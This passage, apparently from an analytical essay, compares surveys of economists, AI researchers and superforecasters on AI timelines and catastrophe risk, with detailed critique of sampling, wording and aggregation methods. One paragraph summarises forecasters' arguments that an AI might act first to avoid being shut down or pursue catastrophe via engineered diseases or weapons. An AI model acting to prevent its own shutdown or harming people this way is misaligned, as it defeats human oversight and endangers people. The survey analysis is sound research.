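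Researchers can fail to find a difference that exists. To show that two groups agree, they would have to choose the smallest gap that matters and show that every plausible value of the true gap is smaller. With about 60 people in each group, the plausible values extend roughly 0.2 on either side of the estimated delta, so even if the estimate were exactly zero, the true gap could be as large as the one in the invented example. Murphy and colleagues are accurate when they say they failed to find evidence of an effect. Their statement that the groups "largely predict similar futures" is a stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on how small a gap has to be for the forecasts to count as similar.

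Supporters of this view can still point to the spread of opinion within each field. If the answers in two groups of equal size follow bell-shaped curves, a delta of 0.3 accounts for only about 7% of the variance. A gap of that size, which LEAP could detect fairly reliably, would leave more than 90% of the variance unexplained. Discipline is therefore unlikely to be the main reason individuals disagree on these questions, although the typical economist and the typical computer scientist may still differ.

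### Which economists took part

The organisers sought economists who study the effects of AI. Of the 391 economists on their original list, about 320 came from searches for highly cited authors on AI, technology or growth, and 60 came from the panel of prominent American economists, who work in all fields. The organisers later roughly doubled the list, mainly by inviting speakers and attendees at events on the economics of AI, some of which OpenAI had organised. The 60 prominent economists made up less than 8% of the final list.

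LEAP's economists therefore resemble Howard and Sylvan's climate specialists more than the mainstream economists whom Nordhaus interviewed. As with climate change, economists who know the subject may agree with the scientists, while other economists expect smaller effects. People may also choose to study the economics of AI because they already expect AI to matter.

The industry group has a similar limitation. Only 20 of its 76 members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 18% of the invited experts worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 8% of those who responded. Several panel members also skip questions because they have inside information. If the most optimistic company staff work at the leading laboratories, LEAP includes too few of them to test the popular idea about industry.

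The computer scientists are also a varied group. The organisers found highly cited authors by searching topics that included earthquake warnings and mineral exploration as well as language models. Some of them may know little more about the newest AI systems than a well-read economist does, which would make a gap between the professions harder to find.

### Shared background material

LEAP's organisers give every respondent the same background information and, where possible, a figure for the current situation. This saves time and makes people less likely to interpret a question differently. Murphy and colleagues warn that it also makes the answers less independent and could make them more alike.

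The question about working hours shows how this could happen. Respondents saw that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of about 4%. An economist and a computer scientist might have given very different forecasts if they had started from their own impressions of current use. Because both saw the 2% figure, their forecasts may have stayed closer to it than they would have otherwise.

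Shared information can't explain all of the agreement between expert groups, because the public saw the same figures and still gave different answers. If training makes economists and computer scientists reason differently from the same facts, giving them the same facts should leave that difference in place. But if they differ because they know different things, the background material would remove part of the gap that LEAP is meant to measure.

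### Which group has been more accurate

If two professions disagreed, their past accuracy would help show which to trust. The best published record comes from a forecasting tournament the institute began in 2022, before LEAP. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public.

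Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than respondents had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated this progress the most.

Early results from LEAP support the same conclusion. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and earlier models had together already solved three.

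In the 2026 wave, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. On 8 May, while the wave was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, more than double the figure when the survey opened. Agreement between groups is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may all be making the same mistake.

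None of these results compares economists with computer scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of its expert groups as more questions resolve. Murphy and colleagues report no correlation between accuracy in the earlier tournament and long-term beliefs, so even if one group is clearly more accurate on short-run questions, that might not settle a disagreement about the long run.

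## The view that sampling and wording create the gaps

Besiroglu contrasted a survey of growth economists with the views of AI researchers who hadn't taken part in it. Other comparisons of the two professions also combine figures from separate surveys. Supporters of this view think the gaps found this way mostly reflect how the surveys were run. The organisers invited different kinds of people, got different response rates, asked different questions and combined the answers differently. Each of these differences can shift the typical estimate, even if the professions agree.

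The best evidence comes from surveys of a single profession. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Her team randomly assigns respondents different versions of the same question, so a large difference between the answers can't come from differences in professional training. If rewording a question changes AI researchers' answers by decades, wording could also explain a gap of decades between their survey and a survey of economists.

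### Who receives an invitation

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues sent the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six venues (five conferences and a journal). Their 2022 survey had covered only two of the conferences. People who had published at those two made up 58% of the 2023 respondents and gave much the same answers as the full sample, so adding the other venues seems to have changed the results little.

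All six venues publish technical work on AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list omits the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who attend those conferences may have the same degrees as the people Grace and colleagues invited but hold different views on which risks matter.

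The label "computer scientists" therefore covers different people in different surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers from computational linguistics conferences, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up. Taken alone, the first survey could suggest a worried profession and the second an optimistic one, but both the questions and the respondents differed, so the results may not conflict.

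### Who replies

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who were invited but didn't answer. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses.

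All respondents received a question about the long-run effects of very advanced AI, and about 58% of those who answered it gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. They make up roughly 9% of the people contacted, and respondents who gave a lower chance make up another 6%. Depending on how the 85% who didn't reply would have answered, the share of all those contacted who would say 5% or more could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. For the median among everyone contacted to be at least 5%, just under half of the people who didn't reply would have to give 5% or more.

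Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. If many researchers declined for the same reasons, the survey overstates how worried the profession is.

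Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also responds to the charge of bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had little reason to expect questions about extinction. Her team also paid respondents $50, after people offered money in a pilot study replied at a substantially higher rate than those who weren't. The payment should attract some researchers who have no strong interest in the subject.

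Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich did. If all of them had answered and given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share of people saying 5% or more would have dropped from 58% to about 49%, and the median would have been just below 5%. Even in this worst case, the typical answer would not be negligible. Of those who started answering, 95% finished, so few people can have quit in protest halfway through.

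Another check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts do not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who know the argument well and reject its premises. AI Impacts tried to reach such people in 2024 by giving those who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

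Some groups were less likely to reply, but the resulting errors partly cancel out. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to take part, suspects that junior researchers are more likely to answer, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the chance people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

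*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a seemingly opposite concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Both biases could be present at once, because a researcher who expects AI to become very powerful soon may also be more afraid of it. A sample with too many such researchers would exaggerate both the speed of AI progress and its danger.

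Surveys of economists also have non-response problems, which is why Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers of the economists they surveyed. When only a small part of a profession answers each of two surveys, and the two groups have different reasons for responding, a gap of a few percentage points between the results could come from who replied.

### How the question is worded

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when AI would outperform humans at everything. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

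| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

These forecasts are still useful evidence of how people answer such questions, though they are three years old and AI has improved a great deal since. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' date for occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

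Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those asked about occupations were not. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite instructions not to.

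The team also estimated the date in a third, indirect way. They asked people how much of the progress needed for human-level performance had occurred in their area of AI since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the question about tasks and 93 from the question about occupations.

Wording had a smaller effect on the extinction estimates. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also received the question about long-run effects, in which they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

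| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, but the median estimate for the second question was twice as high. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Mentioning a specific route to extinction may make it easier to imagine.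 The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who answered the survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The answers to the second question suggest that more detail could have raised the estimates.

The mean in the last row of the table was only a little over half as high as for the other questions, although the same people answered. This is also surprising because the question assumes that very advanced AI will exist, which should raise the estimates, and its worst category could include disasters short of extinction. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave less to the worst one.

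AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About a tenth of those contacted replied, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%.

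The 2023 survey had already produced a median of 10% under one of its three wordings, and the new mean is within the range of the three earlier means. The typical researcher's estimate appears to have doubled from 5% to 10%, but any real increase is hard to separate from the effects of wording and a lower response rate. These two surveys were by the same team and covered the same profession, so the problem is even greater when different teams survey different professions.

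Forecasts about jobs are open to the same objection. Grace and colleagues mention a Gallup poll in which 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In their own survey, 47% of AI researchers thought people should be substantially or extremely concerned about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. The public was asked about a much milder event, so the higher percentage doesn't necessarily show that it is more worried. A researcher could expect AI to destroy many jobs and still consider widespread economic powerlessness too remote to be a serious concern.

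### How people give their answers

The form of the answer matters even when the wording is the same. For questions about dates, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. They asked the other half how likely this was to happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

People asked to name a year put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put it in 2057, 34 years away. Fixed dates also produced later forecasts in the earlier surveys. The team doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives both equal weight, which produces the 2047 figure. If someone had asked computer scientists for years and economists for probabilities, the economists would have seemed 17 years more cautious even if both groups believed the same thing.

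The wording of a question matters more when the probabilities are very small. The Forecasting Research Institute tested two ways of asking college graduates about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second group's estimates were almost a million times lower.

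The ninefold gap between natural scientists and mainstream economists in Nordhaus's survey is far smaller than this difference. A likely reason for the difference is that people tend to use whole numbers when they write percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible may put 1%, because 0% seems to rule it out. The examples may also have had an effect, because someone who has just read about lightning may choose a number near 1 in 300,000 for anything that sounds improbable. The institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

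AI Impacts doubts that the problem seriously affects its own results. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is too high to be a rounded version of a minuscule number. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates than everyone else, even though they had probably come across other rare risks to compare this one with. AI Impacts also notes that, as far as it knows, the effect has been observed only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

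These replies are reasonable for AI researchers, who use numbers all the time, but nobody seems to have run the test on them or on economists. Until someone does, a large ratio between two groups' tiny probabilities is weak evidence that they disagree if one group gave percentages and the other gave odds.

### A top worry is not a probability

University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports the replies to one open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" She was the main person who sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand, and she acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement.

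Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, less than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the impact on jobs (7.1%). The 3.4% depends partly on how the coders divided the categories. They counted the alignment and control of AI (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If all of these were included as existential concerns, the total would be about 10% at most.

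Karanam's data support her conclusion that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. But the title of her article suggests that they aren't concerned about existential risk at all, which doesn't follow, because each person was asked what worried them most. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening or because they feel able to do something about it. Another may give extinction a 1% chance and name it anyway, because nothing else would be as bad.

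A person's top worry depends on how likely they think each harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and what they have been reading lately. A probability estimate covers only the first of these, and for one harm at a time. Even if every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, anywhere from none to all of them could name it as their top worry.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey found both results in one group. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same researchers gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5% or 10%. If they had answered UCL's question instead, many would probably have written about misinformation.

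The two surveys also had different samples. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge of UCL's survey, puts its response rate at 4% and notes that UCL appears to have excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. With a response rate that low, UCL's percentages may not describe the profession well. But the surveys would have produced different numbers even with perfect samples, because their questions measured different things.

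### From answers to a headline

Researchers also have to turn the survey answers into one figure. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement.

Grace and colleagues had three points from each person, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a gamma distribution, which can be steep or have a long tail, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. They entered "never" as 100 million years (the exact number made no difference). They also removed answers in which the probability of reaching a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. Such answers came from 196 people, or 7% of respondents, so even researchers in a mathematical field can have trouble with this kind of question.

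Averaging researchers' probability curves can give a different date from taking the median researcher's date. Suppose three researchers put the chance that machines can do every task by 2050 at 55%, 55% and 10%. The median researcher expects it before 2050, but the average chance is only 40%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress, described earlier, by presenting a forecast of the panel's later verdict as a direct probability. Asking people to forecast such a verdict is a way to score questions that have no objective answer. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, later explained the mistake in full.

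A panellist who answered 23% could think "rapid" had anywhere from almost no chance of winning to almost a 70% chance. With three descriptions to choose from, the winner needs more than a third of the votes, so the higher figure would fit a panellist who expected "rapid" to get either just over a third or none (the upper limit is 0.23 divided by one third, or 0.69). If another survey asked economists directly for the probability of rapid progress and they said 10%, readers couldn't tell from the two numbers which group expected faster progress.

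### Comparisons that fail

The AI researchers' date of 2047 and economists' forecasts of ordinary growth are answers to different questions, so comparing them can exaggerate how much the two professions disagree. The researchers were asked what would be feasible and told to ignore adoption, whereas economists who forecast growth have to consider adoption, regulation, investment and everything else that affects output. An economist could accept 2047 and still predict modest growth until then. The contrast also depends on using the researchers' answer about tasks. Their answer about occupations, 2116, would make them look much closer to the economists.

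The 5% from the AI Impacts surveys also can't be validly compared with economists' estimates of an AI catastrophe in LEAP. The AI Impacts figure includes permanent disempowerment, which need not involve any deaths, whereas LEAP's threshold is a number of deaths. Two of the three AI Impacts wordings also have no deadline. AI Impacts' respondents spent about 15 minutes on a whole set of questions, much less time per question than LEAP's experts. UCL's 3.4% can't be compared with either figure, because it isn't a probability.

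Timing can also create a gap. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' estimate of when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Comparing economists surveyed in 2022 with AI researchers surveyed in 2023 could therefore have shown a 13-year gap that came from the 14 months between the surveys. Economists surveyed in 2026 may likewise expect more from AI than computer scientists did in 2023, only because they have seen newer systems.

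These objections don't show that the professions agree, since a difference in wording could hide a real gap as easily as create one. They are also much weaker against LEAP and the 2026 economic study, where economists and other groups answered the same questions in the same form at about the same time. Wording alone can't explain any gap there, so supporters of this view have to argue that the samples were unrepresentative because of who was invited or who replied.

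Defenders of this view could also reply that the same wording may affect the two professions differently. Economists are used to considering whole occupations and the parts of a job that are hard to automate, so they might give similar dates for tasks and occupations, where AI researchers give dates 69 years apart. The two professions would then seem to agree under one wording and disagree under the other. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning members of each profession to one of the two wordings.

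## Estimates of catastrophe

Economists and computer scientists have rarely answered the same question about an AI catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers usually leave economists out, and the best-known comparison of risk estimates is between specialists and superforecasters. LEAP includes both economists and computer scientists, but its panel had not yet estimated the risk of catastrophe when the Forecasting Research Institute announced in November 2025 that it saw no systematic differences between the panel's expert groups. The institute's staff said then that later waves would include some risk questions.

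### LEAP's questions

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. The same threshold applied to catastrophes from any source and to those caused directly by AI.

Panellists answered under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute published these medians for all the experts together:

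| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very low starting point.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate. For the median expert, that share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

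This is the only survey that could show whether economists and computer scientists disagree about catastrophe, but separate results for economists, computer scientists, company staff and policy researchers haven't yet been published. The published summary also leaves out the spread of the experts' answers and the superforecasters' median for catastrophe.

The medians show how much of a gap could come from beliefs about the speed of progress. Suppose that both professions put the risk at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, and that these are the only two scenarios. Economists who give rapid progress a 10% chance would then put the overall risk at 2.8%, and computer scientists who give it a 40% chance would put it at 5.2%. Even a group certain of rapid progress and a group certain of slow progress would differ only by a factor of five. Any larger gap would require some disagreement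 about how dangerous a given level of AI is.

Panellists also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so it is consistent to think a small disaster likely and a catastrophe very unlikely.

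*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for "catastrophic" outcomes, but with a much lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, compared with about 800 million deaths in LEAP. The 272 experts surveyed gave estimates over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning in between. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no extra precautions.

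### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is still the most detailed comparison of specialists with superforecasters on this subject. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could persuade each other. They recruited experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change and existential risk in general.

The tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She may have swapped the two numbers, because her results include answers from 88 superforecasters.

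Participants revised their forecasts and written arguments with a team over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good arguments. They could not reward accuracy about 2100 in the usual way, so for any date after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher when those predictions were closer to the others' actual forecasts.

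The tournament's definition of catastrophe was essentially the same as LEAP's, which makes it possible to put the AI estimates side by side:

| Median chance that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

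The organisers defined human extinction as a world population below 5,000. The AI experts' median estimate of its probability by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' estimate was between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The ratios were much larger for earlier dates. For 2030, the experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 200 times for extinction, although both groups thought these outcomes very unlikely by then.

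The tournament's AI experts gave a higher figure for 2100 than LEAP's experts gave even when assuming rapid progress. This is surprising, since AI advanced a lot between the two surveys. The most likely reason is that the two panels contain different people. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so their lower figure could reflect a disciplinary gap. It could also reflect recruitment, since LEAP found many of its members through citation counts, while the tournament attracted people who wanted to argue about existential risk. Results by expert subgroup would help separate these possibilities.

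The gap extended beyond AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Measured in percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

These differences show little about the effect of academic discipline, because two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, without regard to their degrees. A philosopher who wrote about AI risk could count as an AI expert, and a computer scientist with a strong forecasting record could count as a superforecaster. The groups differed in their knowledge of the subject, their forecasting records and their social backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which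 treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### How far individuals differ

Estimates varied far more within each group than between the group medians. In the tournament's raw data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Of the 29 AI experts who answered, all but two gave probabilities between about one in a thousand and near certainty, spread fairly evenly over that range. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

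Such figures can exaggerate the disagreement that matters. Someone who says one in a million and someone who says one in a trillion differ by a factor of a million, but both think extinction won't happen. People who say 1% and 50% differ only by a factor of 50, yet would probably want very different policies. The answer format also affects answers near zero the most.

The gap between the medians probably reflects a real disagreement between the typical specialist and the typical superforecaster, despite the wide spread of answers. The uncertainty in a median depends on how closely the answers cluster around the middle. For total extinction risk, readers of the institute's announcement noted that the upper end of each group's 95% confidence interval was only two to five times the lower end.

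When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers between different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), so they may have believed that AI safety was underfunded relative to the danger.

### Four months of argument

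The teams disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter and about how it could kill so many people. According to Hadshar, forecasters with low estimates stressed how difficult this would be. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Humans would also be reluctant to give AI control of anything critical, and they would defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

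Forecasters with high estimates replied that there are many possible routes to catastrophe, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. It could have a reason to act first if it expected people to shut it down. It could also cause a catastrophe without hostility, by using up resources humans need. They also expected companies to give AI control of critical systems because doing so would be much more efficient.

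Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments. They think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

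The first of these observations is weak evidence. Someone who thinks today's systems are harmless but much more capable ones will be deadly would give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because the participants had months of discussion in which to learn what the others thought.

Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast, and that their teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements properly. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer specialists to make the case for high estimates. The lack of movement in the estimates therefore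 doesn't show that better conversations would fail. The institute later ran a more structured debate with 22 people.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, favoured people with low estimates. Among the best fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% for AI experts and 1.82% for superforecasters, so most of the gap disappeared. But that fifth included only five AI experts. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted one another well, and many already knew each other's views. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well.

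### Testing the short-run forecasts

Although experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, their results on AI were different. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
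| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were much less surprised, which could mean that they understood the technology better. But on climate technology they were less accurate than superforecasters. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts by more. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own subject, which was correct for AI but not for carbon capture.

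The typical forecaster of either kind did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen.

Short-run accuracy was unrelated to long-run beliefs, which is unsurprising because the forecasters most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same predictions for 2024 and disagree only about 2100, their accuracy in 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. Some questions about 2030 should be more useful. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while experts gave 9%.

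Superforecasters might have given higher estimates of risk if they had expected AI to improve as quickly as it did. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much higher. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, where AGI meant cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They then did the same for "transformative AI", defined by growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year.

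| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Assuming AGI raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high. These answers suggest that disagreement about the speed of progress explains part of the gap, and disagreement about what very capable AI would do explains much of the rest. The numbers are rough. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and didn't name AI as the cause, and superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% in the main tournament. The true effect of assuming AGI may therefore have been smaller than the table suggests.

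By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. If the two groups disagreed about catastrophe mainly because they expected AI to progress at different speeds, their estimates of catastrophe should also have mostly converged. The superforecasters' answers from LEAP's ninth wave could show whether this happened.

### Where the respondents came from

An older survey recorded respondents' academic disciplines, which the tournament did not use to define its groups. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* to about 550 people. Of the 170 who responded, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers, 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists, 10 were mathematicians or physicists, and 19 were from other fields or named none.

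Respondents assumed that machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom reported the answers according to where they had found the respondents:

| Source of names | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
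|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

People from the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. Everyone assumed that such machines would arrive, so doubts about their arrival can't explain the difference. People from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors gave almost the same arrival dates, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by ten percentage points.

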